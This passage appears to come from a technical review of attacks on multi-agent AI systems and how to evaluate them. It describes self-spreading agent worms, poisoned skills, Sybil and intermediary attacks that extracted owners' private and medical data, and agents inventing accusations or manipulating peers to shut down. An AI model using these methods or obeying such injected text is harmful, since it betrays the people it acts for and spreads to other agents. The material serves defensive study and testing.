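*Agent Smith* (2024) simulated up to a million agents, all running LLaVA-1.5, an early open model that reads both images and text. The attacker put one altered image into the memory of one agent. The agents then chatted in random pairs, and almost all of them became infected and behaved harmfully. Each infected agent meets only one partner per round, so the number infected can at most double each round. At that rate, the image could reach a million agents in 20 rounds. The paper derives a condition under which a defence is certain to contain the spread, but leaves open how to build a practical one.

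*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) used text instead. The message overrides the agent's task, assigns it a job suited to its tools, carries any data collected so far, and makes the agent copy the whole message into its output. The copying mattered most in chains where each agent saw only part of the earlier conversation. A version without the copying step struggled to get past the second agent.

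The attack failed more often on GPT-3.5 than on GPT-4o because GPT-3.5 was worse at copying text accurately, not because it was more careful. Among the failed attempts with the self-copying version, GPT-4o had ignored the attack in 66% of cases and GPT-3.5 in only 9%. GPT-3.5 more often garbled the message or did nothing useful with it.

Lee and Tiwari also simulated small towns of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents that talked in random pairs. Each agent recalled three memories at a time, chosen partly by how important a language model rated them. The infectious message scored 1.94 out of 10, so agents soon stopped recalling it and the infection died out after three turns. In the model above, this forgetting shortened d enough to bring R below 1. When the message also manipulated the rating, it scored 10 and infected every agent, in 4.7 turns with 10 agents and about 10.7 turns with 50.

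### Four attacks on a live platform

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on a working internal platform with more than 100 agents. Each agent acted for a person and used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or a version of GPT-5. A timer activated each agent every few minutes. The agents could post and vote in a public forum, send direct messages, trade goods and spend money. The platform already limited how often they could post and use tools, and took some tools away from agents with poor ratings.

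In the first attack, one agent received a message framed as a relay game, with instructions to send back private data from its owner's wallet, pick another agent from the directory and forward the message to it. The message reached all six agents in the test group, and each disclosed data. It then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents hit their action limits. By then it had triggered over 100 model calls, which the platform billed to the agents' owners.

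Each agent forwarded this message to one other, so it travelled in a single chain and didn't multiply. It spread using only the platform's ordinary tools for messaging and looking up agents, without a skill package.

The second attack spread a false accusation. The attacker got one agent to post that another was behaving suspiciously, then nudged a few others to vote and comment. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, and some of the agents invented supporting details. The agent that posted the accusation wrote 108 of the comments. One agent objected that the thread was a witch hunt and received more downvotes than upvotes. Much of the spread happened because popular posts on the forum reached agents that nobody had contacted.

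For the third attack, the attacker registered three agents with official-sounding names. All three wrote to each victim about the same invented audit, and each named the other two as able to confirm it. This is a Sybil attack, in which one person poses as several. One victim received all three messages within eight seconds. It replied with the names of five agents it had exchanged private messages with, along with the dates and a summary of each conversation. Another victim added the attacker's text to its own system prompt, so the attack could keep affecting it after the conversation ended. Some agents refused, and one replied that several agents saying the same thing is not a credential.

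The last attack used an intermediary. The attacker told one agent that it was another agent's "onboarding buddy" and should ask about that agent's set-up. The intermediary then wrote its own message to the target, which was friendlier and more detailed than the attacker's. Over five messages, the target disclosed its owner's disability accommodation, medical schedule, pharmacy and emergency contact, and the intermediary reported them to the attacker. The target dealt only with a helpful peer and had no sign that an attacker was involved. The intermediary's owner didn't know about the exchange.

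### What these cases can and cannot show

A single success shows that an attack is possible, and these attacks worked on a running platform whose agents had weeks of history. The cases also show how the attacks worked, including how the intermediary removed the trace of the attacker. But Microsoft Research gives no success rates, so the cases can't show how often such attacks work, which models resist them best or whether R would exceed 1 across the whole platform.

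The relay message shows why the number of attempts matters. Suppose each of the six agents complied independently with the same probability. A full chain of six would form in 53% of attempts if that probability were 90%, but in fewer than 2% if it were 50%. If the researchers tried only once, the result suggests that agents usually complied. If they tried 50 times, even agents that refused half the time would more likely than not have produced at least one full chain.

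In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six OpenClaw agents, four on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6, with email accounts, chat and the ability to run commands. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents fail. Shapira and colleagues say they weren't trying to estimate failure rates.

In the clearest case of spread between these agents, a researcher persuaded an agent to help write a "constitution" for its chat server and store a link to it in memory. The researcher could still edit the document and later added "holidays" on which the agent should behave in certain ways. On one of them, the agent tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down. It also shared the link with a second agent without being told to. The attacker could change the document after the agent had come to trust it, as with a web page that a skill fetches at run time.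 However, the document wasn't a skill, and the case documents only one hop, from the first agent to the second.

In another case, a researcher told two agents to keep responding to each other, and they did so for at least nine days, using about 60,000 tokens. The loop led them to write a skill for coordinating their work, but a skill hadn't started the loop. Later, a researcher posing as an agent's owner got the agent to email a false accusation to everyone on its mailing list. The accusation reached them all from that one infected agent, without any forwarding.

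Attacks also failed to spread in some of their tests. A researcher tried to get an agent to publish a fake system notice with hidden instructions for any agent that read it. The agent decoded the instructions and refused, and it refused again when the researcher put them in an image. A few refusals by one agent, like a few successful attacks, are too little evidence to estimate the risk.

### A worm that travels as a skill

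Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, did measure success rates. (Microsoft Research refers to a worm called ClawWorm, which appears to be the same one.) They tested an unmodified version of OpenClaw on a private network. OpenClaw loads a file of standing instructions at the start of every session, and an agent can edit its own file. The worm uses this in three steps:

1. An infected agent persuades another to add the worm's text to its instruction file.
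2. At the next restart, the new victim loads the file and carries out the attacker's command.
3. A rule in the same text makes the victim pass the worm on whenever it replies in a shared channel.

The rule in the third step removes the need for a directory, since the worm goes to whichever agents are in the channel.

The researchers compared three routes for the infected agent to use: sharing a link to a web page, recommending a skill on ClawHub, or sending the text directly. They tested each route with three harmful commands and five models, running each combination 50 times for a total of 2,250 trials. A trial counted as a success only if all three steps worked.

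| Model | Web page | Skill | Direct message | All routes | All routes, first attempt only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% | 54% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% | 48% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% | 46% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% | 22% |
| Average | 51% | 82% | 55% | 63% | 46% |

Skills were the most successful route on every model except MiniMax-M2.5. GLM-5 resisted most direct messages and web pages but accepted the skill 90% of the time. This fits the earlier finding that agents treat a skill's text as instructions to follow. However, Zhang, Wei and colleagues say they scripted parts of the test, including pre-installed skill packages. The agents behind the 82% figure may therefore have had fewer chances to refuse the installation than they would in real use.

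Attacks also spread further through skills. In 30 test chains per route, each with up to five hops, the average chain was 4.8 hops long for skills, 4.1 for web pages and 3.0 for direct messages. A skill or web page stays the same however many agents recommend it, but a direct message has to pass through a model at each hop, and its instructions became vaguer and less authoritative along the way. The test chains apparently used MiniMax-M2.5, the model that was easiest to infect.

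The attack also works in Hermes Agent, a separately developed framework. A skill adapted to pass the installation scanner succeeded there in 57% of 60 trials, compared with 91% for the skill route on the same model in OpenClaw. The rate is lower partly because Hermes loads skills in stages, so the harmful part isn't loaded until a task calls for it.

### From success rates to an epidemic

Zhang, Wei and colleagues used these rates to project how the worm would spread among 40,000 agents. They assumed that each infected agent meets five others per cycle, which gives 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 new infections per cycle for MiniMax-M2.5 and 5 × 0.40 = 2.0 for Kimi K2.5. They call this number R₀, but it covers only one cycle, and an agent that stays infected for many cycles infects far more.

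Their model also lets operators clean a share g of the infected agents in every cycle. Early in an outbreak, the number of infected agents then changes each cycle by a factor of

(1 + c × p) × (1 − g)

At the average success rate of 63%, with five contacts per cycle and half of all infected agents cleaned per cycle, the infection still grows by a factor of 4.15 × 0.5 = 2.08. With one contact, the factor is 1.63 × 0.5 = 0.82, and the infection dies out. But if operators clean only 5% of infected agents per cycle, the infection grows by a factor of 1.55 even with one contact. Combining message limits with faster cleaning can therefore stop an infection that neither measure would stop alone.

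The figure of five contacts was assumed rather than measured. The test channels also had no ordinary traffic to distract the agents and no people who might notice a strange request. Zhang, Wei and colleagues expect a real outbreak to be slower. The projection is useful for comparing countermeasures, but not for forecasting an outbreak on OpenClaw.

### Limits on hops and messages

Microsoft Research recommends several safeguards for networks, including limits on hops, but reports no tests of how well they work. The only related evidence is that existing limits on actions eventually stopped the relay message.

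A hop limit gives each message a counter and blocks it after a fixed number of transfers. If each infected agent infects two others, a limit of three hops confines the outbreak to 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 agents besides the first, or 84 if each infects four. The limit has to be high enough for legitimate tasks to finish. Even the small price-list job needs three hops from the Browser to the FileManager.

A counter attached to the text wouldn't have stopped the intermediary attack, because the intermediary wrote a new message. The software would have to record which incoming message prompted each outgoing one and carry the count over, which is hard when an agent acts on something it read days ago. A worm that spreads as a skill creates a similar problem, because each victim downloads the skill from the registry.

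Rate limits reduce the number of contacts per cycle and give people more time to react. They wouldn't end an outbreak if nobody used that time, because an infected agent could still reach the same number of victims more slowly. The false accusation drew 299 comments despite the platform's 30-minute gap between posts.

### Quarantine and cleaning

Quarantine cuts an infected agent's links to others while someone inspects it. Restarting the agent isn't enough to remove the worm. Zhang, Wei and colleagues ran 90 tests of persistence, and in all of them the worm was still in the instruction file after five restarts. An operator has to restore a clean copy of the file, and the agent can still be reinfected if nothing else has changed.

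Blocking the harmful command doesn't end the spread either. When the researchers restricted which commands agents could run, the attacker's commands never ran, but 75% of agents still saved the worm and 70% still passed it on. An operator who checked only for damage would have missed these infections.

OpenClaw's sandbox stopped the worm completely. It confines an agent's file changes to a temporary container, so the worm never reached the permanent instruction file. The sandbox would also discard legitimate changes to that file, and the study doesn't report how many ordinary tasks the sandboxed agents completed. None of the 82 readable OpenClaw configuration files that the researchers found on GitHub had the sandbox turned on, although people who publish their settings may not be typical users.

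Written warnings helped less. With no warning, the attack succeeded 65% of the time on four of the models. A general call for caution lowered this to 55%, and a detailed rule against changing the instruction file at another agent's request lowered it to 37%. Even with the detailed rule, the attack succeeded 50% of the time through the skill route. These figures come from only 20 trials per combination of route and command.

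### Records of who told whom

The victim of the intermediary attack couldn't have identified the attacker from its own messages. A record of all messages would show that the attacker wrote to the intermediary shortly before the intermediary started asking questions, and that the answers went back to the attacker. The record could also help an operator find every agent a worm had reached. On a network with several owners, someone has to keep this record and be allowed to read private messages, which may be harder to arrange than the software.

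Agents can use a simpler record themselves. Lee and Tiwari put the sender's name in front of each message to show the recipient that it came from another agent and not from the user. By itself, this lowered the attack's success rate by only 5%. Combined with marks around text from other agents, it stopped every attack in their test. But they wrote those attacks by hand, and when they adapted one to a defense that used only the marks, it succeeded 76% of the time.

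### Independent witnesses and shared warnings

Checking who owns each account could have exposed the three fake auditors on Microsoft Research's platform, and making new accounts harder to create could have discouraged them. But identity checks aren't enough, because honest agents can also depend on the same source.

Shapira and colleagues saw this happen with two honest agents. A researcher emailed both, claiming to be their owner and saying an impostor had taken over the owner's chat account. The agents correctly refused to believe it. But they checked by asking the chat account, which an impostor would also have answered, and then treated each other's agreement as further evidence. A better check would use a channel the suspected impostor doesn't control, such as a phone call to the owner.

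Some agents spread protective habits without being asked. In Shapira and colleagues' study, one agent warned another that a researcher had made the same suspicious request to both, and the second agent decided to stop complying with such requests. On Microsoft Research's platform, an agent's privacy manifesto became one of the top posts. Other agents later used its wording when they refused attacks that had worked before.

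Microsoft Research suggests that this made the network more resistant, but it gives no refusal rates from before and after the manifesto. The warnings also spread through the same forum as the false accusation, which had looked like a warning about a suspicious agent too. An agent that trusts every popular warning would be easier to turn against an honest peer. Testers could measure the benefit by running the same attacks, including false warnings, on two copies of a network, one with the manifesto and one without.

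## How these attacks compare with prompt attacks on a single agent

In a prompt attack on a single agent, the attacker's text reaches one model, which acts on it. Most skill-based and topology-based attacks also exploit a model's tendency to trust text from unknown sources. They can differ from a prompt attack in five ways, though few differ in all five.

### What skills and other agents change

A single agent both reads the hostile text and acts on it, so one refusal ends the attack. In a multi-agent system, the agent that reads the text may not be the one that does the damage. In TOMA, the routed attack by Liang and colleagues, a browsing agent reads the text and an agent with file access carries it out, seeing only a request from another agent. A poisoned skill is closer to an ordinary prompt attack in this respect, because the agent that loads it usually also acts on it.

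A multi-agent system can also lose track of where text came from. The software around a single agent can track which passages came from a web page and mark them as untrusted. That mark is lost when another agent rewords the content, as the intermediary on Microsoft Research's platform did when it turned an attacker's short instruction into a friendly questionnaire.

An injected web page normally stops affecting an agent when the session ends, but a skill persists across sessions. In the SkillJack tests, most of the effect of a poisoned log remained after the researchers deleted the log, because the system had already turned it into a skill. A single agent with long-term memory can also retain hostile text, though.

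A single agent usually receives the whole attack, even if the attacker spreads it over several messages. In the refund attack by Xu and colleagues, two corrupted agents each supplied part of a false justification, and no honest agent had the job of comparing the parts. A monitor that reads the full record can compare them, but it may still miss the attack. When Xu and colleagues ran Salesforce's guardrails on full records of such attacks, accuracy varied widely depending on which agents the attacker had corrupted.

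The attacker may also need to know more than in a prompt attack on a single agent. TOMA rarely caused a harmful action when the attacker didn't know the graph. Poisoned skills require less knowledge, since the injections in Skill-Inject succeeded about as often whatever the user asked for.

### Do single-agent methods fail against groups?

Before building TOMA, Liang and colleagues tested two existing attacks, Crescendo and the pop-up attack, against both single agents and groups of agents. Crescendo starts with harmless questions and works up to a harmful request in small steps. The pop-up attack shows a fake window to an agent that operates a computer. The single agents ran in OSWorld, a test environment for such agents, and the groups ran in Magentic-One, LangManus and OWL.

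| Model | Crescendo, single agent | Pop-up, single agent | Either attack, all three groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 66.7% | 0% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 53.3% | 60.0% | 0% |
| Doubao-vision-pro | 46.7% | 76.7% | 0% |

*ATLAS*, a 2026 paper on an attack method of the same name, reports very different results. It covers 25 attack objectives, four business settings (finance, software development, healthcare and security monitoring) and four target models. Crescendo, GOAT and TAP, three methods designed for single models, also did well against these groups of agents. GOAT uses a language model to conduct a hostile conversation, and TAP generates many variants of a prompt and drops the weak ones.

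| Method | Attack success rate | Queries per objective | Queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | 85.9% | 5.7 | 6.6 |
| GOAT | 82.5% | 10.7 | 13.0 |
| TAP | 75.3% | 9.3 | 12.4 |
| Crescendo | 63.1% | 10.7 | 17.0 |

The last column is the average number of queries divided by the success rate, assuming that the averages include failed objectives. ATLAS's success rate is only 3.4 percentage points higher than GOAT's, a gap that chance could easily produce even if each method had made 400 attempts. ATLAS's clearer advantage is that it needed about half as many queries.

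*Multi-Agent Red Teaming*, a guide by ATLAS's developer, Dreadnode, attributes the saving to how the method chooses and adapts its attacks. ATLAS first estimates the system's defences, for example whether its tools have checks and how readily its agents accept delegated work. It then chooses among eight modes of attack, which differ in how they frame the request, where the text enters the system and how many messages they use. After each attempt, it shifts towards modes that led to real actions. If an agent agrees to a request but calls no tool, ATLAS tries again through a message between agents, so that a different agent might make the call.

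### Why the two tests disagree

Crescendo, the only method in both tests, never worked on groups in one but worked 63.1% of the time in the other.

Part of the contrast in Liang and colleagues' table comes from the attacks having different goals. An attack on a single agent succeeded if the agent clicked on a pop-up or gave a wrong answer, while an attack on a group had to cause a harmful action such as deleting a file. In LangManus, the pop-up's instruction did reach the Browser, which might have counted as a success by the single-agent standard.

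TOMA's results suggest that an exposed agent in a group is about as easy to manipulate as an agent working alone. When GPT-4o agents encountered the attack in web pages viewed as images, they passed on instructions for harmless but irrelevant actions in 60% to 68% of attempts. The pop-up attack had worked on a single GPT-4o agent 66.7% of the time. These rates use different definitions of success, but they suggest that the older attacks failed mainly after the exposed agent had accepted the text.

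The change of goal doesn't explain why Crescendo did so much better in *ATLAS*, where success also required an action. The scoring there was strict. According to Dreadnode, a persuasive answer doesn't count unless a dangerous tool runs, and for tools with legitimate uses the scorer also checks the details, such as whether money went to an outside account. Several other differences could explain the gap:

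- **Entry point.** Crescendo depends on a conversation. An attacker who can talk to the entry agent and read its replies can adjust each message, whereas a web page gets no reply. Dreadnode's software also allows an attack to place text in a tool's output or in a message between agents. TOMA's attacker has no access to internal messages. A method that uses this access can skip the agents that might have dropped the text.
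- **Distance.** Dreadnode's test environments for the same four settings have three agents each, so a request to the entry agent needs at most two hops. LangManus needs three from the Browser to the FileManager. If each agent passed on an untailored instruction 30% of the time, 9% would survive two hops and 2.7% would survive three. Distance would therefore matter, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gap.
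- **Fit with the task.** An agent whose job is to transfer money may not find another transfer request strange. Deleting files is harder to justify when the user only wanted a summary of a web page. When Liang and colleagues ran TOMA without knowledge of the graph, GPT-4o systems still carried out irrelevant but harmless actions about 17% of the time, compared with under 5% for harmful ones.
- **Model.** In a separate comparison of ten models in *ATLAS*, attacks succeeded 62.9% of the time on GPT-4.1, 38.6% on GPT-4o-mini and 0.7% on Claude Opus 4.6. The choice of model can therefore change the result by more than 60 points.

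Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Liang and colleagues' single-agent percentages are all multiples of one-thirtieth, which suggests 30 attempts each. If they also made 30 attempts on each group, zero successes would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 10%, but not with 63.1%.

Single-agent methods can therefore work against groups, but text written for one agent often seems to get no further than that agent if the privileged agent is several hops away and the requested action doesn't fit the task. The earlier finding that prompts from PAIR and TAP usually failed to reach the intended sub-agent also supports this. A direct test would run Crescendo on one system with one goal and vary only the entry point and the number of hops.

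### A rate depends on what the attacker already controls

Claude Opus 4.6 resisted 99.3% of attacks in *ATLAS*, while Xu and colleagues' method, MAStrike, succeeded 61.8% of the time on the newer Opus 4.7. The two tests measure different things, so these results don't show that Opus became less secure. *ATLAS* mostly measures whether outside text can make the agents misuse a tool. MAStrike starts with two compromised agents and measures whether the others let those two agents' false reports lead to a forbidden action.

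Attacks also succeed more often when the attacker gets more tries. *Adaptive Adversaries* presents a benchmark of 21 scenarios in which a language model attacks an agent and revises its approach after each reply, while the agent treats every round as a new conversation. With the same scenarios and models, attacks succeeded 0% to 1% of the time in the first round and 8.3% to 19.0% over 15 rounds. The 15-round rate was 8.3% for Opus 4.6 and 11.1% for GPT-5.4. Three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many different successful attacks as the best single attacker, so a test with one attacker can miss many of them.

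The table lists these results alongside some from earlier sections. The tests also differ in goals and software, so the table isn't a ranking of attacks.

| Test | Model | What the attacker has | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ATLAS* | Opus 4.6 | Access to the entry agent, tool outputs or messages between agents | 0.7% |
| *Adaptive Adversaries* | Opus 4.6 | 15 rounds, with revisions | 8.3% |
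| Jia and colleagues (SkillJect) | Opus 4.6 | One poisoned skill, revised after failures | 29.2% |
| Zhu, Lyu and colleagues (skill cascades) | Opus 4.6 | At least two altered skills on one agent, in attacks that had already worked once | 76.5% |
| Xu and colleagues, four older methods | Opus 4.7 | Two compromised agents | 0–1% |
| Xu and colleagues, MAStrike | Opus 4.7 | Two compromised agents, chosen and coordinated | 61.8% |

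A published rate applies only once the attacker has the powers that the test assumes. The chance that matters to an operator is

chance of gaining those powers × success rate with them

If we ignore the difference between the models, an outsider would do better with MAStrike than with ATLAS only if the chance of taking over the right two agents were above about 1.1% (0.7 / 61.8). Exceeding that threshold might be easy for a supplier who provides both agents and very hard for someone who can only edit a web page.

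Xu and colleagues exclude the agent that holds the dangerous tool, because an attacker who already controls it has effectively succeeded. By contrast, an attacker with a budget of zero has to get past every safeguard from outside. A success rate reported without the attacker's budget could reflect either of these cases or anything between them.

The budget alone isn't enough to interpret a success rate either. The four older methods also had a budget of two compromised agents, but they almost never succeeded on Opus 4.7. Two agents are a third of the six that an attacker could compromise in the bank, but a much smaller share of the software company's 20 or so. MAStrike still worked more often in the software company, so the choice of agents mattered more than their share of the system.

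### From a marketplace to a network

Microsoft researchers have suggested that models that do well elsewhere can struggle in a network. *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (Huang, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports that prompt injection worked on smaller models such as GPT-4o in an earlier simulated marketplace, while frontier models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 were nearly immune. It adds that even frontier models such as GPT-5 struggled in the later network tests.

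The example of a nearly immune model was Sonnet 4.5, but the network ran on OpenAI models, so the comparison doesn't show the same model passing one test and failing the other. The article also describes malicious messages spreading through more than 100 agents, but in Microsoft Research's original account, the self-spreading message reached only six.

Another experiment in the article suggests that a strong model can fail without a network. A buyer and a seller traded coffee beans over five turns. The seller valued each bean at $4, so selling for less meant a loss. When GPT-5.1 played both sides without special instructions, all 1,000 games ended at a price that benefited both. The researchers then gave the buyer bargaining strategies that a language model had derived from Wikipedia articles, many on unrelated subjects. When the buyer used these odd pretexts, GPT-5.1 sometimes sold at a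 loss.

This experiment involved only two agents, and an unfamiliar kind of argument made the difference. The relay game and the fake auditors in the network tests may also have worked partly because they were unfamiliar. To separate the effect of unfamiliarity from the effect of the network, testers would have to run the same model and the same pretexts with and without a network.

### Are these attacks a distinct kind?

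A sceptic could argue that these attacks are all prompt injection with more steps. If models stopped following instructions in untrusted text, TOMA would fail at the Browser, a worm would stop at its first recipient, and most poisoned skills would have no effect. Microsoft Research recommends that developers train models to treat messages from other agents as untrusted input.

A more resistant model could help a group more than a single agent. TOMA's harmful instructions succeeded about 41% of the time in the seven-agent chain with GPT-4o, where each later agent passed on roughly 93% of those it received. If a better model lowered that share to 80%, the success rate would fall to about 17%, even if the entry agent did not improve. The benefit would be smaller if the agents shared a weakness, which is likely when they all run on the same model.

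Other agents can also filter out attacks without any special defence, because they summarise, drop irrelevant material or object. In the *Agents of Chaos* tests, two agents resisted a repeated manipulation together without being told to cooperate. Bau Lab's (2026) account of the tests identifies both as Claude Opus 4.6. But one of them had been too compliant with people other than its owner in other tests, so an operator can't count on this behaviour.

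The sceptic's argument is weaker where an attack doesn't need a model to follow instructions from an untrusted source. In BADSKILL, the hidden code runs without the agent's model having a chance to refuse. In the refund attack, the honest agents follow no hostile instruction but accept a false report as true, which even a model that ignores every injected command could do.

More capable models aren't always more resistant, either. In *The Capability Paradox*, Liu, Holz and colleagues (2026) hid harmful requests in plausible professional stories that contained none of the usual markers of an injected command. Worker agents reported on these stories to a manager, which decided what to do. Over 42,000 trials with 12 manager models and seven worker set-ups, attacks succeeded more often on average when the workers were more capable. One possible reason is that more capable workers write more convincing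 reports. Upgrading only the workers could therefore make such a system less safe.

A second kind of failure comes from delegation. Dreadnode's *Attacking Multi-Agent Systems* gives the example of a treasury agent that refuses a stranger's request to transfer money but obeys when a trusted colleague passes it on. Testing this agent alone, with direct requests, would make it look safe. The example is an illustration from a company that sells testing software, not a measured result, but GPT-4o showed a similar difference in the TOMA tests.

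*Agent-Fence* (2026) tests how design affects security by using the same base model in eight common agent designs, which differ in how they plan, store memories, use tools and delegate. The designs were vulnerable to different attacks, which supports treating design as a separate source of risk. But some failures appeared in nearly every design despite safeguards in the prompts, which suggests that design does not account for all of the risk.

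Most of these attacks probably exploit an old weakness in models, with permissions, stored skills and links between agents determining how much harm the attacks can do. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* likewise attributes security to complex interactions between model, architecture and setting, and recommends testing whole systems because nobody can yet predict a system's security from its parts.

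## What an evaluation has to cover

Testing a whole system takes far more runs than testing its parts. A company with eight agents and a dozen skills couldn't practically test every combination of skill, route and group of compromised agents. Much of the planning is therefore deciding what to leave untested and working out which attacks the evaluation could miss as a result.

### Recording the graph that the agents use

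A test plan starts with a list of the agents, their tools and skills, and the links between them. The developers' diagram is a good first draft, but agents may have ways to reach each other that the diagram omits. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI evaluation had communicated with each other.

Suppose the Browser in the price-list system saves each page it reads to a shared folder, and the FileManager opens files in that folder while tidying up. The diagram puts three hops between the website and the FileManager, but text that goes through the folder skips the Supervisor and the Planner. To find links like this, a tester runs many ordinary tasks and logs whatever one agent writes and another later reads, including messages, files, memory entries and skills. Comparing the log with the diagram gives two useful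 lists:

- Links in the log but not in the diagram are unplanned channels. Existing filters and approval steps probably don't cover them, so the tester should try them early.
- Links in the diagram but not in the log carried nothing during the trial. The tester needs new tasks that use them.

A log can miss rare links. If two agents contact each other in one task out of 100, a trial of 50 tasks has about a 60% chance of missing the link. The tester should also check that the software blocks connections that are meant to be impossible, since a rule in an agent's prompt is a weaker barrier.

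State left over from one run can also distort the next. Xu and colleagues avoid this in MABench, their benchmark of three simulated businesses, by starting every case in a fresh process with a freshly prepared environment. But a full reset would erase any attack designed to persist. When Ning and colleagues test skills that rewrite themselves, they copy the altered skill package from the first task into the environment of the second. A tester should likewise reset everything except the part where the attack is supposed to persist.

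### What has to vary

An attack can depend on any of at least seven settings. The table gives examples for the price-list system after adding an agent that reads email.

| Setting | Values to try | What testing only one value could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Skill and version | The current folder-tidying skill, the previous version, an altered copy | A skill that was clean when someone reviewed it can become harmful in an update |
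| Stage of use | Installation, first task, later task, after a restart | The damage may occur only when a later task reuses the skill |
| Entry agent | The Browser, the email reader | One agent may pass on text that another would drop |
| Path | Through the Supervisor and Planner, through the shared folder | A route may bypass the agent that does the checking |
| Compromised agents | None, one, two | Two agents can back up each other's false reports |
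| Attacker's goal | Delete contracts, leak them, falsify the final report | An agent that refuses to delete files may still leak them |
| Model | Each model in use and its planned replacement | The same attack can work often on one model and almost never on another |

Every attack test also needs a control run without the attack, because agents sometimes delete the wrong file on their own. Without a control, the tester would count those mistakes as successful attacks.

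Installing a poisoned skill doesn't guarantee that the agent will use it. Before writing their fixed-payload attacks, Ning and colleagues therefore looked at records of agents doing each task with clean skills, and kept a file as a possible target only if agents had reached it in at least 30% of those runs. This avoids many wasted runs, but it also excludes files that agents rarely open, which an attacker could still use if enough people installed the skill.

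### Counting the combinations

The number of ways to choose k items from n is n! / (k! × (n − k)!). With 12 skills, this gives 66 pairs and 220 triples. Eight agents form eight groups of one and 28 groups of two, or 36 groups in all. Suppose the tester tries 10 attacker goals against each group and runs each test 20 times, because a model may respond differently to the same input. That requires 36 × 10 × 20 = 7,200 runs.

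At two minutes per run, one computer would finish the plan in ten days, but that covers only one model and one set of skills. Repeating the plan for each of the 66 pairs of skills would take 475,200 runs, or about 22 months on the same computer. Running tests in parallel would save time, but each run also costs money in model use.

Published evaluations are already large, even though they don't cover all of these settings. The skill-cascade tests by Zhu, Lyu and colleagues took 15,336 runs (213 cases × 24 combinations of model and agent product × 3), each with a single agent.

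### Cutting the number of runs

Evaluators may be able to test every group of agents in a small system, as Xu and colleagues did with the 64 groups that six agents form in their simulated bank. With four kinds of task and 20 examples of each, testing every group once per example takes 5,120 runs. This leaves no group untested, but a dangerous group may still look safe if the attacks were poor. Each extra agent doubles the number of groups, so ten agents would need 81,920 runs.

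For larger systems, a tester can use stratified sampling, which means sorting groups of agents by size and testing some of each size. Xu and colleagues did this for groups of up to three agents. The method estimates the average effect of compromise on the system fairly well, but it is bad at finding a single dangerous group. Twenty agents can form 1,140 different groups of three. If only one of those groups can carry out the attack, a random sample of 40 has a 3.5% chance of including it.

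Combinatorial test designs also reduce the number of runs, by including every pair of values from different settings in at least one run instead of trying every full combination. The table shows a design for three settings with two values each.

| Test | Model | Skill version | Entry agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Old | Browser |
| 2 | A | New | Email reader |
| 3 | B | Old | Email reader |
| 4 | B | New | Browser |

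This design uses four tests to pair each model with each skill version and each entry agent, and each skill version with each entry agent. Testing every combination would take eight. However, model A never runs the new skill version with the Browser as the entry agent, so the tests would miss an attack that works only with that combination.

Covering every pair of values instead of every combination saves more runs as the number of settings grows. A pairwise design needs at least one test for each combination of the two settings with the most values. For the eight-agent system, those are the 36 groups and the 10 goals, so the minimum is 360 tests. The tester can add three models, two skill versions and four stages of use without exceeding 360, because the new values can be spread across the existing tests. With 20 repeats of each test, the pairwise design takes 7,200 runs, while testing every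 combination would take 172,800.

Designs of this kind also work for skills that are either installed or not. Seven well-chosen configurations of 12 skills are enough to try each of the 66 pairs in all four ways, with both skills installed, only the first, only the second, and neither. Covering every triple in the same way takes about 15 configurations. Since each configuration contains several skills, the tester can't tell from a failure alone which of them caused it, but can remove them one at a time to find out, much as Zhu and colleagues did with their cascades. The tester also has to check the logs to confirm that the agent loaded both skills of a pair. If it loaded only one, the configuration hasn't tested the pair.

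Finally, a tester can start with the paths that could do the most damage, which run from agents that read outside material to agents that can delete files, run commands or move money. This is probably the best use of the first few hundred runs, but the tester can be wrong about which agents matter. In the refund attack on the simulated sales department, the agent that reviewed past payments couldn't issue refunds, but its false report was essential. Keeping some runs for randomly chosen groups and paths gives the tester a chance of finding attacks that depend on such agents.

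### Deciding what counts as success

Suppose the attacker wants the FileManager to delete a folder of contracts. A single yes or no at the end of the run hides most of what happened. The tester learns more by recording how far the attack got:

1. The Browser opened the page with the hostile text.
2. The instruction appeared in the Planner's plan.
3. The FileManager tried to delete the folder.
4. The folder was gone at the end of the run.

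If the attack never gets past the first step, the test measures the Browser's behavior, not the FileManager's resistance. Ning and colleagues reported that self-rewriting skills succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.4% of all runs and in 41.5% of the runs where the agent engaged with the poisoned file. These rates imply that the agent engaged with the file in only about 23% of runs (9.4 / 41.5). The other roughly 77% gave no evidence about whether it would have resisted.

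The third and fourth steps can also have different results. If a sandbox stops the deletion, the agent was unsafe even though the system was safe, and an operator who later loosens the sandbox will want to know that.

An agent's statements don't reliably show what it did. It may say it will delete a folder but never call the tool, or delete the folder and describe the deletion as routine maintenance. The scorer should check which tools ran, as in the ATLAS tests. Dreadnode's *Red Teaming an Agent*, the documentation for the company's testing software, extends this check to tool calls by agents further down the chain.

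According to the abstract of *ATLAS*, all the results were based on evidence of tool use, but the documentation makes exceptions for goal hijacking and memory poisoning, where the agent's agreement counts as a successful attack. If the published tests followed the same rule, the reported success rate may include attacks in which no dangerous tool ran. For memory poisoning, a tester can usually get stronger evidence by checking what the agent stored and then running a later task that uses it.

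Some harms involve no forbidden tool call at all. When a cascade of skills removes a drug warning from a doctor's summary, someone has to compare the summary with the patient's records. Zhu and colleagues gave this job to a language model with a written list of criteria for each case. To check the judge, two people relabelled 30 of its decisions. The agreement was 0.86 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

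κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

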